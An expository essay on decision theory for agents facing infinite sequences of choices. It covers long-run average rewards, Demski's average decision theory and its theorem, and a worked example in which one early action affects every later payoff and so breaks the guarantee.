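# Can an agent's early actions be neglected in the limit when they affect every later reward?

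## What does it mean to judge an agent only in the limit?

The textbook problem in decision theory is a single choice, but many problems, including nearly all problems of learning, involve an agent that chooses again and again with no last occasion. Theorists often judge such an agent only by how it does in the long run. Under this standard, no finite number of early mistakes counts against the agent. That seems reasonable as long as the agent loses, with each mistake, only what it would have gained on that occasion. If one early action changes everything the agent can gain afterwards, it is much less clear that a guarantee about the long run is useful.

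### Rounds, payoffs and the long-run average

The usual setting is an infinite sequence of decision problems, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each problem is a round. In round $n$ the agent takes an action $a_n$ and receives a payoff $u_n$, a number that measures how well the round went. Payoffs below lie between 0 and 1 unless an example gives other figures. The rounds need not be separate from one another: in general the payoff of round $n$ may depend on every action up to then,

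$$u_n = u_n(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n).$$

A strategy is a rule that determines the agent's action in every round from what it has observed so far. "Always pull the left lever" is a strategy, and so is "pull the left lever until it fails to pay, then switch for good". Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, call a strategy a policy and a payoff a reward.

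Write $u_n(s)$ for the payoff in round $n$ to an agent that has followed strategy $s$ since round 1. The average over the first $n$ rounds, and the long-run average, are then

$$A_n(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(s), \qquad A(s) = \lim_{n\to\infty} A_n(s).$$

Adding up payoffs cannot rank a strategy that earns 1 in every round against one that earns 0.5, because both totals are infinite. Averaging can, since the averages are 1 and 0.5. Averages are often criticised as a way to compare things of different lengths. Schwarz, in *Aggregating utility across time*, points out that an average favours adding one miserable stage of −5 to a happy life of six stages at 10 over adding three passable stages of 3 (the averages are about 7.9 and 7.7). That objection doesn't apply here, because infinite sequences all have the same length.

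Discounting is the other common way to keep totals finite. It multiplies the reward in round $n$ by a weight that shrinks as $n$ grows, so early rounds count most. With a weight of $0.99^n$, the first 100 rounds carry about 63 per cent of the total weight. A discounted total calculated from round 1 is therefore not a judgement in the limit. Discounting can still be used to make one. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) does this by recalculating the discounted future reward from each new round and examining how that value behaves as the number of rounds grows.

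The long-run average does not always exist. Suppose the payoff is 1 for one round, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on in blocks that double in length. The running average then keeps swinging between about 1/3 and about 2/3. This is less of a problem in a Markov decision process, where the odds of the next state and payoff depend only on the current state and action. With finitely many states, as *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes, the average exists for every strategy that depends only on the current state. Some strategy also attains the best average, a classical result that *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) starts from.

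When payoffs depend on chance, $u_n(s)$ usually stands for the expected payoff. An action that leads with equal chance to a payoff of 1 forever or 0 forever has an expected long-run average of 0.5, though the average in any single run is either 1 or 0. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, warn that an average over many imagined runs can be a poor guide to the one run an agent actually experiences.

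### Why early payoffs vanish

An agent that earns 0 in the first 1,000 rounds and 1 in every round after that has an average reward of $(n-1000)/n$ after $n$ rounds, for any $n$ above 1,000. Its average is 0.5 after 2,000 rounds, 0.9 after 10,000, and 0.999 after 1,000,000. In the limit the average is 1, the same as for an agent that earned 1 from the first round.

The same is true for any fixed number of rounds, not only 1,000. If two streams of payoffs differ only in their first $k$ rounds, their averages after $n \ge k$ rounds differ by at most $k/n$, because the payoffs in any one round differ by at most 1. With $k$ fixed, even at one billion, this difference goes to zero as $n$ grows.

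The long-run average is thus a limit-based criterion, a standard of good choice that no finite number of rounds can by itself satisfy or violate. Whatever the payoffs in the first million rounds, the long-run average would be 1 if every later payoff were 1, and 0 if every later payoff were 0.

This indifference can lead to worse decisions even in very small problems. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) describes a process that can stay where it is forever, with a reward of 0 each round, or leave once, with a single reward of either +1 or −1 and 0 in every round after that. Leaving is better if the single reward is +1 and worse if it is −1. In both cases, staying and leaving have the same long-run average of 0, so an algorithm that ranks decisions by that average alone may take the penalty or pass up the gain and still count as optimal. Either mistake leaves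 the agent one point worse off in total and does not affect its later rewards.

### Early payoffs and early actions

An early action can affect more than its immediate payoff. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) uses an environment where the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where every later payoff is 1, or to "hell", where every later payoff is 0. A judge could ignore the payoff of round 1 and lose nothing, but not the action of round 1, because it is the only choice that affects the later payoffs.

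Such an action has a persistent effect, meaning that it changes the payoffs of all later rounds, whatever the agent does afterwards. The calculation with 1,000 bad rounds doesn't justify neglecting it, because that calculation compared streams of payoffs that differ in finitely many places, and an action with a persistent effect produces streams that differ in infinitely many. A long-run average of 1 is arithmetically possible after any finite record of payoffs, but this agent can no longer achieve it after the wrong first action in Leike's environment.

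The long-run average can depend on early actions. By definition, $A(s)$ is the average for an agent that has followed $s$ since round 1, so it is 1 for a strategy that starts with the action leading to heaven and 0 for one that starts with the other action. The same holds in less extreme cases. In a Markov decision process, the states may fall into separate regions that the process, under a given strategy, never leaves once it has entered them. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* sets out that the long-run average from a given starting state is then the sum of the regions' averages, each weighted by the chance of ending up in that region. If a first action leads with probability 0.7 to a region with an average reward of 0.9 and with probability 0.3 to a region with an average reward of 0.1, its expected long-run average is 0.66. A first action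 with different odds would have a different average.

Judging an agent in the limit sometimes reveals a risk that is easy to miss in the short run. Baumann and colleagues imagine a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for each unit of time on the road. A direct route takes 10 units of time but runs through a crowd, where someone has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot on each trip. A safe route takes 20 units. On a single trip, the direct route has the higher expected payoff, about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 trips and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000. With probability 1, someone eventually destroys it, and every payoff after that is 0. If each trip counts as a round, the long-run average payoff is 0 for the direct route and 80 for the safe one.

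So the long-run average is adequate for judging complete strategies, but a problem arises when the agent has to learn which strategy is best and is guaranteed only to succeed eventually. Suppose the guarantee is that from some round on the agent will choose exactly as the best strategy would. In Leike's environment, an agent can take the action that leads to hell in round 1, copy the best strategy from round 2 onwards, and so meet the guarantee with a long-run average of 0. Two strategies are convergent if they choose the same actions from some round on. A guarantee that the agent's behaviour will converge on the best strategy is therefore a guarantee about payoffs only where convergent strategies have equal long-run averages. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) proposes average decision theory, which relies on a condition of this sort, and acknowledges the problem that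 arises without it.

### Why accept a guarantee about the limit at all?

An agent that starts out ignorant generally can't be guaranteed to act optimally in every round, so we can't avoid this weakness by requiring such a guarantee. Suppose one of two levers always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the agent has no idea which is which. Whichever lever it pulls first, it loses a point in the world where the other lever is the good one. Tossing a coin only spreads the expected loss between the two worlds. But if the agent pulls one lever and switches if it gets nothing, it loses at most one point in either world, and its long-run average reward in both is 1, the highest possible.

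Lattimore and Hutter argue more generally that an agent that does not know its environment must spend some time exploring, and that it cannot follow the best strategy while it explores. Leike reaches a similar point by elimination, considering eight standards for an agent that must learn in an unknown and possibly very complicated environment. Several are impossible to meet, one is met by every strategy, and others depend on the agent's initial beliefs. Leike finds only asymptotic optimality both objective and non-trivial. It requires the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best still attainable to shrink to zero.

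No single $N$ suits every problem, so a guarantee can't just let the agent learn for $N$ rounds and judge it then. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) shows this with a process that starts in state A, moves to state B with a small probability $p$ per round, and moves back with a smaller probability $p'$. One strategy earns 1 per round in A and nothing in B, while a second earns nothing in A and 1 per round in B. Neither strategy affects the movement between states. With $p = 1/2000$ and $p' = 1/20000$, the process spends one round in eleven in A in the long run, so the long-run averages are about 0.09 for the first strategy and 0.91 for the second. However, the first strategy stays ahead in expected total payoff for roughly 3,400 rounds. Judging by that total at round 1,000 would therefore favor the strategy with the lower long-run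 average, and for any later $N$, small enough values of $p$ and $p'$ would produce the same error.

We can set a deadline for an agent to perform well if the class of problems is narrow enough. Leike reports that Auer and colleagues proved in 2009 that in Markov decision processes where every state remains reachable, a learner's total shortfall after $t$ rounds grows no faster than about $dS\sqrt{At}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and $d$ is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. Dividing by $t$ shows that the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, in a time that grows with the square of $d$ and of $S$. Upper bounds on $d$, $S$ and $A$ therefore give a time by which the learner will be doing well. Without them, we have only the guarantee that it will do well in the limit.

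A guarantee about the limit is therefore best read as a minimum requirement. Failing it is a serious defect, because it means the agent has not learned to act well even with unlimited time. But an agent that meets it may still act badly for its first billion rounds, which matters because every real agent runs for a finite number of rounds.

### Two comparisons, and a trap

Whether early actions drop out of the judgement depends on what the agent's payoffs are compared with. In the comparison from the start, they are compared with what another strategy would have earned if the agent had followed it since round 1. Damage from an early action then counts for as long as it lasts, because the other strategy would not have caused it.

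We can judge an agent from its current position by taking its past actions as given and comparing it with the best it could still do. This comparison excludes anything those actions have already made impossible.

A trap is a situation with poor payoffs that no later action can escape. An agent in Leike's hell has a shortfall of 1 in every round when the comparison runs from the start, and 0 when it runs from the agent's current situation.

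## How does average decision theory choose, and what does it promise?

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed average decision theory on 21 May 2017 in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*. He mainly wanted an agent to get one kind of decision right, and he introduced an infinite series of choices as a way to do that.

### A bet on a digit of pi

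The decision comes from a thought experiment, *Counterfactual Mugging*. An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, so paying now gains the agent nothing. Before the toss, though, an agent that would pay had an expected gain of ($10,000 − $100)/2 = $4,950, compared with nothing for one that would refuse.

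Updateless decision theory recommends paying. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best by the probabilities it had before it observed anything, and sticks to it. This works for a coin because the agent can use its probabilities from when heads and tails were equally likely.

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives $10,000 to agents that would have paid had it been even. The digit is 8, so the predictor asks. An agent that can calculate the digit knows that it could not have been odd, which makes the missed $10,000 seem irrelevant. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that standard theories of rational choice assume an agent can carry out every relevant computation. Those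 theories give no help here, because such an agent is never uncertain about a digit of pi.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for paying anyway. Suppose an AI cannot calculate the millionth digit of pi and has to write a successor program that can. The successor will face the predictor, and the AI will receive the proceeds. Deciding whether the successor should pay is the same as deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any AI willing to bet on unknown digits should take that bet. An AI that would refuse to pay once it knew the digit would therefore want its successor to reason differently from itself.

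One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* did not accept that the problem is well posed. The reader asked whether one should also pay if the predictor replaced the digit of pi with the number 0, and what it would then mean to ask how the agent would act if 0 were odd. The reader concluded that there is no objective answer to how an agent would behave if a false mathematical statement were true, so the result depends on how someone happened to program the predictor.

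### What the theory takes for granted

Demski was responding to Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. A logical inductor works like a market in which simple programs trade bets on the statements.

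The first obstacle is that an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and a trader with most of the market's wealth bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly. The bet is void unless the agent takes the $10. The agent trusts the market price and takes the $5, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next round. If the agent occasionally tried each action at random, the trader would lose some of these bets, but Garrabrant warns that even a rare bad action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions.

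The second obstacle is that the agent is uncertain about a digit of pi. An agent can return to its starting probabilities for a coin, but a logical inductor has no fixed set of starting probabilities, so there is no obvious way to make the agent updateless about mathematics.

Demski assumes the first problem is solved and asks whether the second can then be solved too. He supposes a logical counterfactual, a trusted formal method for working out what payoff an agent would have received if its program had produced different outputs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) had treated logical counterfactuals as a promising direction, but supposing that one is available is a large assumption. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists logical counterfactuals among the unsolved difficulties for an agent that is part of the world it acts on, because such an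 agent isn't given a function that turns each possible action into a result.

A trusted counterfactual does not by itself favour paying, because it correctly shows that handing over $100 in this round gains nothing. Demski places the decision in a sequence, in which round $n$ uses the $n$th digit of pi. Over many rounds, an agent that always pays when asked does much better than one that always refuses. An agent that chooses by average payoff over the sequence will therefore pay, even in rounds where it knows the digit.

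### The rule for choosing

The agent starts with a finite list of strategies $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and a switching margin $\varepsilon > 0$. Each strategy fixes an action for every round number. The agent can follow any of them in round 1. In each later round $n$, it does the following:

1. It finds the strategy $B_x$ that it followed in round $n-1$.
2. For every strategy $B_m$ on the list, it uses the logical counterfactual to calculate $A_{n-1}(B_m)$, the average payoff it would have had so far if it had followed $B_m$ since round 1.
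3. If some $B_y$ has $A_{n-1}(B_y) > A_{n-1}(B_x) + \varepsilon$, it switches to $B_y$ and takes the action that $B_y$ prescribes for round $n$. Otherwise it keeps to $B_x$.

Demski doesn't specify which strategy to choose if several pass the test in step 3. The natural choice is the one with the highest average.

Suppose an agent has two strategies, "pay when asked" and "refuse", with a margin of $10, and starts by refusing. The first decimal digit of pi is 1, which is odd, and the agent receives nothing because it would have refused. Before round 2, it calculates that paying would have averaged $10,000 and refusing $0, so it switches. The second digit is 4, so the predictor asks for $100, and the agent pays even though it can easily calculate that the digit is even. Seven of the first ten digits are odd, so the average for paying after ten rounds is $6,970. This average will approach $4,950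 if odd and even digits are equally common in the long run, which mathematicians expect but have not proved.

Step 2 compares what the options would have earned from the first round onward, without using the agent's own payoffs. An agent that switches to $B_y$ in round 500 does so because of what $B_y$ would have earned over the previous 499 rounds, when the agent may have been doing something else.

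The averages stop at round $n-1$ because the payoff in round $n$ usually depends on the decision the agent is still making. Leaving out one round makes no difference in the limit. If the earlier payoffs are too hard to calculate in time, the agent can use a logical inductor's estimates of the averages instead. These estimates may be poor for a very long time, but they have the same limits as the true averages.

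In a comment on his proposal, Demski says averaging is like pretending not to know which problem in the sequence one is facing. The agent still knows the digit but doesn't use that knowledge when it selects a strategy.

### When do early differences wash out?

Demski states two conditions on the sequence of problems. The simpler is independence, under which the action in one round has no effect on the payoff in any other. Write $D(m)$ for the agent's action in round $m$. A sequence is independent if, for all $m \neq n$ and every action $a$,

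$$u_n = u \;\rightarrow\; \bigl(D(m) := a \;\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\;\; u_n = u\bigr).$$

The boxed arrow denotes the logical counterfactual, "if this were so, that would be so". In words, if the payoff in round $n$ is $u$, it would still have been $u$ had the agent done $a$ in round $m$. The bets on digits of pi are independent because each depends only on how the agent would act in that round.

The theorem needs only a weaker condition, tail-dependence, which concerns convergent strategies, those that eventually choose alike. A sequence is tail-dependent if, for every convergent pair $B$ and $C$,

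$$\lim_{n\to\infty} A_n(B) \text{ exists} \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \lim_{n\to\infty} A_n(C) \text{ exists and } \lim_{n\to\infty} A_n(C) = \lim_{n\to\infty} A_n(B).$$

Every independent sequence is tail-dependent, because convergent strategies then have different payoffs in only finitely many rounds.

Tail-dependence also allows earlier actions to affect later payoffs, as long as the effect on the average fades. Suppose an agent earns 1 in every round if it acts correctly in round 1, and $1 - 1/n$ in round $n$ if it doesn't. The mistake lowers every later payoff, whatever the agent does afterwards. The total loss is about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds and about 14.4 after a million, so the average loss per round falls from about 0.0075 to about 0.000014, and the long-run average is 1 in both cases. Leike's environment with heaven and hell is not tail-dependent, because two strategies that differ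 only in round 1 can have long-run averages of 1 and 0.

Demski's reading of the sequence makes this condition seem more natural than it would for an agent that lives through the rounds in order. He says that $n$ doesn't stand for time. Each round is a separate decision problem, and the agent averages over the others only to do well in the one it faces. If an action in one round affects the payoff in another, he thinks of this as an interaction between separate versions of the agent.

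### The theorem and its proof

Let $D$ now stand for the whole strategy of an agent that follows average decision theory. Demski's theorem says that if the sequence is tail-dependent, and every strategy on the list has a long-run average, then $D$ has one too, and

$$A(D) \;\geq\; A(B_m) - \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } B_m \text{ on the list.}$$

So in the long run the agent falls short of the best strategy on its list by at most the margin. If three strategies have long-run averages of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.65 and the margin is 0.1, the agent must eventually give up the first, which trails the third by 0.15. It may stay with the second forever, since that trails by only 0.07.

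The proof has to show that the agent stops switching. Every running average approaches its limit, and the list is finite, so there is some round $N$ after which all of them stay within $\varepsilon/10$ of their limits. Suppose the agent switches from $B_x$ to $B_y$ after that. At that moment the running average of $B_y$ is more than $\varepsilon$ above that of $B_x$. Each of the two can be off by at most $\varepsilon/10$, so

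$$A(B_y) \;>\; A(B_x) + \varepsilon - \tfrac{2\varepsilon}{10} \;=\; A(B_x) + 0.8\,\varepsilon.$$

Each late switch therefore raises the long-run average of the agent's strategy by more than $0.8\,\varepsilon$. The agent can never return to a strategy it has dropped, so with $M$ strategies on the list it can make at most $M-1$ late switches. Replacing $\varepsilon/10$ with a smaller number brings the guaranteed gain from each late switch as close to $\varepsilon$ as we like.

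Demski's own proof is shorter but not quite right. He says that the agent will never switch again once each average varies by less than $\varepsilon/2$. But the strategy in use at that point may still be more than $\varepsilon$ behind another. Its limit may also be exactly $\varepsilon$ below another's, in which case a tiny fluctuation could cause a switch at any later time. The agent makes at most one more switch after that point if it always moves to the strategy with the highest average, but it can make several if it may move to any strategy that passes the test. The number is finite either way, so the theorem still holds.

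After its last switch, the agent follows a single strategy $B_x$ forever, so $D$ and $B_x$ are convergent, and $A(D) = A(B_x)$ by tail-dependence. Because the agent never leaves $B_x$, no other strategy's running average ever again exceeds $B_x$'s by more than $\varepsilon$, so $A(B_x) \geq A(B_m) - \varepsilon$ for every $B_m$.

The proof needs tail-dependence only in this step. The algorithm selects $B_x$ for what it would have earned from round 1, but the agent starts following it later. Without tail-dependence, the agent isn't guaranteed the same long-run average.

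An agent with no margin can do very badly. Suppose one strategy earns 0.5 in round 1 and then alternates between 0 and 1, while another earns 0 in round 1 and then alternates between 1 and 0. Both have a long-run average of 0.5. An agent with no margin always follows the strategy that is ahead, and from round 2 on that strategy always earns 0 in the next round, so the agent's long-run average is 0. With a margin of 0.1, the agent makes its last switch in round 5, because the gap between the two averages, $0.5/n$ after $n$ rounds, is then too small to trigger another. After that it earns an average of 0.5, as both strategies do. Demski notes that a margin of zero would be safe if a single strategy were known to be the best, since the lead can keep switching forever only between strategies whose averages have equal limits.

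The theorem also assumes a finite list of strategies. With infinitely many, there may be no round by which all the averages have settled, even if each settles eventually. Demski doubts that either the margin or the finite list can be removed. The requirement that the averages have limits also excludes some simple cases, such as a strategy that earns 1s and 0s in blocks of doubling length. The theorem guarantees that there is a last switch but puts no bound on when it happens.

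### The choice of sequence

The agent pays when the digit of pi is even because the sequence also contains odd digits. If we give it only the rounds where the digit is even, the predictor asks for money every time, an agent that always pays averages −$100, and the agent learns to refuse. Average decision theory can therefore recommend either paying or refusing in the same situation, with the same digit and the same predictor, depending on which other problems are in the sequence. Demski counts this dependence as a big limitation.

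The composition of the sequence does the work that a prior probability does in updateless decision theory. If a fraction $q$ of the rounds have odd digits, the long-run average for paying is

$$10{,}000\,q - 100\,(1-q) \;=\; 10{,}100\,q - 100.$$

This is positive when $q$ is greater than 1/101, or about 1 per cent. An updateless agent that assigned probability $q$ to an odd digit would get the same threshold from the same calculation. The margin raises the threshold slightly for an agent that starts by refusing.

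Some of the earlier objections to paying depend on which sequence of problems the agent faces. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* complained that a predictor who knew the digit beforehand could reliably extract money. The reply was that the predictor offers the game whatever the digit is. In Demski's terms, the objection was about the sequence of even digits, and the reply was about the sequence of all digits. The question about whether 0 is odd has a similar answer. If the sequence asks about 0 every time, paying costs $100 in every round, so the agent refuses. The theory can't provide a reason for using one sequence over another.

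Demski considers asking for good behaviour on many sequences at once. This seems possible to him if no sequence is part of another. But the even digits are part of the sequence of all digits, and these two sequences give opposite advice. As a rule of thumb, he suggests using the broader sequence, as one might choose the broader prior, but he doesn't expect anyone to find a universal sequence. Later the same year, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* preferred a method that needs no such sequence and selects a policy early in the agent's calculations.

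### Asymptotic decision theory and the button

Demski presents his proposal as related to asymptotic decision theory, which dates from late 2016. Both use a finite list of strategies and have guarantees only in the limit. In asymptotic decision theory, the agent also has to learn which model of its situation is correct. It has a list of models, each a function that takes a strategy and returns a payoff. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* divides the theory into two parts, one that picks a model and one that imitates the strategy that does best under that model.

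The agent chooses optimistically among the models that pass what *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* calls a reality filter. In each round, a model passes only if the payoff it predicts for the agent itself is close to the payoff the agent actually expects. The tolerance shrinks to zero over time. Among the models that pass, the agent picks the one whose best strategy has the highest predicted payoff, and follows that strategy. If the payoff is lower than predicted, the model is less likely to pass next time. The agent needs no random experiments because optimism already leads it to try whatever might be very good.

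The theory is judged by an average. Strategy $a$ dominates strategy $b$ in a model $E$ if

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(E_i(b) - E_i(a)\bigr) \;\leq\; 0,$$

where $E_i(a)$ is the payoff that the model gives to $a$ in round $i$. This means that the average amount by which $b$ outperforms $a$ doesn't stay above any positive number as the rounds go on. Like the long-run average, it ignores any finite number of bad rounds.

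But the agent maximises its expected payoff in the current round, not an average over rounds, so it refuses to pay in the bet on pi. By the time it chooses, it regards the digit as settled, so paying is worth −$100. Demski's agent compares averages over all rounds so far, and pays. Demski also thinks that tail-dependence covers more problems than the older theory's conditions, which he thinks fit only problems where the best strategy makes the same move every time. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* also describes the original conditions as very restrictive, and says they excluded even predicting a sequence of bits.

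The older theory's guarantee was also less secure, since *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives a counterexample to the original theorem that the agent dominates every strategy on its list. In the counterexample, the agent earns 1 if its move matches that of an opponent who chooses independently with the same probabilities, and 0 otherwise. "Always left" and "always right" both earn 1, but the agent rates them equally, mixes them half and half, and earns 0.5 on average. In October 2018, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* proved a repaired result with a stricter filter. If the true model is on a finite list and passes the filter, the agent's average shortfall goes to zero relative to an agent that knows the true model and plays whatever looks best in it. A comment on that result questions its value, because the choice that looks best in the true model does not always earn the most.

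Extending the result to an infinite list of models is hard, and an example with a button shows what can go wrong. One model predicts a reward of 1 on every press. A second predicts a shock on the first press and a reward of 1 on every later press, a third predicts two shocks before the rewards begin, and so on without end. A final model, the true one, predicts a shock on every press. After $k$ shocks, the agent has ruled out every model that predicted fewer than $k$, but the model that predicted exactly $k$ remains, and it predicts a reward on the next press. The optimist therefore presses again, however many shocks it has received. If the list allowed for at most 100 shocks before the rewards began, the agent would stop after 101.

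An agent using average decision theory, with "always press" and "never press" on its list, handles this button easily. If a shock counts as −1, not pressing counts as 0, and the margin is 0.1, an agent that starts by pressing gets one shock, sees that never pressing would have averaged 0, and stops for good. It can do this because it learns what pressing would have earned from the logical counterfactual, which Demski assumes is correct, whereas the optimist has to press to find out.

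Suppose the button does pay 1 for each press after the first 100, and the agent starts by not pressing. After 223 rounds, "always press" would have averaged (223 − 200)/223, or about 0.103, which is just over the margin, so the agent starts pressing in round 224. It then receives 100 shocks in a row, because only actual presses count toward the first 100. It keeps pressing through the shocks because the comparison doesn't include its own payoffs, and from round 324 on it earns 1 every time. Its long-run average is 1, the same as if it had pressed from the beginning.

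## What goes wrong when one early choice changes every later payoff?

The agent with the button started pressing 223 rounds late and lost 223 points. This doesn't lower its long-run average, because it still earned points from the button once it started. Near the end of *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski admits that his theory fails when a loss like this continues forever. If the decision in even one early round matters forever, he writes, "the agent will ignore this in its choices". He calls this problematic but doesn't work through an example.

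### The first-choice example

A small example, made up for illustration and not taken from Demski, shows what happens. Call it the first-choice example. There are two actions, L and R, and round 1 pays 0 for either. From round 2 on, the payoffs are as follows:

- R pays 1 if the agent's first action was R.
- L pays 0.5 if the agent's first action was L.
- Every other combination pays 0.

The agent uses average decision theory with two strategies on its list, "always L" and "always R", and a margin of 0.1. It happens to start with "always L".

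| Round | Average so far for "always L" | Average so far for "always R" | Agent's action | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | none yet | L | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | L | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | R | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | R | 0 |

Before round 2 the two averages are equal, so the agent stays with L and earns 0.5. Before round 3, "always R" would have averaged (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and "always L" (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. The 0.25 gap exceeds the margin, so the agent switches to R. But R gives a reward only to agents that began with R, and this one began with L, so it earns 0 in round 3 and every later round.

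It also never switches back. After $n$ rounds the two averages are

$$A_n(\text{always R}) = \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad A_n(\text{always L}) = \frac{n-1}{2n},$$

and the gap between them only widens, towards 0.5. After 1,000 rounds the agent has actually averaged 0.0005 per round, while the strategy it is following would have averaged 0.999. This difference has no effect on its behaviour, because the rule for switching makes no use of the payoffs the agent has received.

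The best strategy from the start was "always R", with a long-run average of 1. After the agent played L in round 1, the best it could do was keep playing L, for a long-run average of 0.5. Instead, it averages 0. Unlike an agent in Leike's hell, which can do nothing to improve its reward, this agent could earn 0.5 in any later round by playing L. Even tossing a fair coin in every round after the first would have given it an average of 0.25.

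With any margin below 0.5, the gap eventually exceeds the margin and the agent switches. A margin of 0.49 only delays the switch to round 52. A margin of 0.5 or more would keep the agent on L, but then the theory could not be used to distinguish a strategy worth 1 from a strategy worth 0.5 in any other problem. The result does depend on the starting strategy. If the agent had started with "always R", it would have earned 1 in every round from the second on, and Demski's rule gives no reason to start with one strategy rather than the other.

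### Neglect and imitation

Two things go wrong here, and a theory can have either fault without the other. The first is neglect, where the agent chooses its first action without considering how much depends on it. The second is imitation, where the agent's later actions copy a strategy whose success depended on a different first action.

An agent can neglect an important choice even when it has data from earlier rounds. Suppose that the first 100 rounds all pay 0, and that the action in round 100 fixes the later payoffs as the first action did before. The agent has 99 rounds to prepare, but both averages are still 0 when it reaches round 100. It therefore stays with L, earns 0.5 in each of rounds 101 to 126, and then switches to R and earns 0 forever. The averages cover only past rounds, so they can't reflect the consequences of the action in round 100, which all come later.

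Imitation arises because the logical counterfactual for "always R" replaces the agent's action in every round, including round 1, while switching to "always R" changes only its actions from round 3 on. The counterfactual is correct that an agent that had always played R would have averaged 0.5 after two rounds, but that agent has a different past from the one that switches in round 3.

Demski came close to this point later in 2017. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* observes that someone outside a decision problem can substitute different agents and see how each one does, but for an agent inside the problem, "things are just the way they are". In the first-choice example, one of those things is that the first action was L.

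The obvious repair is to hold the agent's actual past fixed when comparing strategies, but this takes more than a small change to the rule. With the past fixed, every strategy has the same record for rounds 1 to $n-1$, the payoffs the agent actually received, so all the averages are equal and the agent never switches. To tell the strategies apart, the agent would have to calculate what each will earn in future rounds or try the actions out.

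Oesterheld and colleagues take the second course in a theory of what they call boundedly rational inductive agents. Such an agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an action in every round and promises a payoff for it. The agent also estimates its own payoff. Two conditions apply:

- In the limit, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual payoffs on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have a reason to reject it. It has to test the hypothesis by taking the recommended action, and the payoffs in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

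If this agent begins with L in the first-choice example, acting on the hypothesis "play R and expect 1" yields 0 whenever the agent tests it from round 2 on. Each test adds 1 to the shortfall, so the agent has good reason to reject the hypothesis. Acting on "play L and expect 0.5" yields the promised 0.5 in every round after the first. The agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.5. By the first condition, its average payoff must then also be at least 0.5 in the limit, which is the best still available after L. The theory avoids imitation because the agent judges a hypothesis by what happens when the agent itself acts on it.

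The first action is still neglected, because both conditions concern the limit. An agent can satisfy them after either first action, and its long-run average reward will be 1 if it starts with R and 0.5 if it starts with L. Oesterheld and colleagues say openly that they want the agent to learn whatever gives the highest reward in the present round, "regardless of what consequences that has for future decision problems". If L gave 0.1 in round 1 and R still gave 0, this aim would favour L, although starting with R yields 0.5 more in every later round. Their agent is designed to neglect later consequences in every round, however early or late.

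### Where the proof breaks

Most of the proof of Demski's theorem still works in the first-choice example. The list is finite, and both strategies have long-run averages, 0.5 for "always L" and 1 for "always R". From round 21 on, each running average stays within 0.05 of its limit, which serves as the tolerance $\varepsilon/2$ in Demski's proof. The agent last switches strategies in round 3 and ends up following "always R", which is the right strategy by the theorem's standard because its long-run average is the highest on the list.

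So the agent's whole strategy $D$, which plays L twice and then R forever, is convergent with "always R". The proof then sets their long-run averages equal:

$$A(D) = A(\text{always R}).$$

This step fails because the left side of the equation is 0 and the right side is 1. The equation requires tail-dependence, the condition that early differences have no effect in the limit, but here a difference in round 1 has a permanent effect. The theorem would have guaranteed the agent a long-run average of at least 0.9.

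The proof requires this equation only for $D$ and the strategy that the agent settles on, not for every convergent pair, so an agent that starts with "always R" does well in the same sequence. Tail-dependence is sufficient for a good result but not necessary. Without it, the result depends on where the agent started.

Demski says that the agent's behaviour breaks down quickly outside the theorem's conditions. How badly depends on the size of the persistent effect. Suppose that switching late to the final strategy $B_x$ leaves the agent with a long-run average lower by $\delta$ than if it had followed $B_x$ from the start. The rest of the proof is unaffected, so

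$$A(D) \;\geq\; A(B_m) - \varepsilon - \delta \qquad \text{for every } B_m \text{ on the list.}$$

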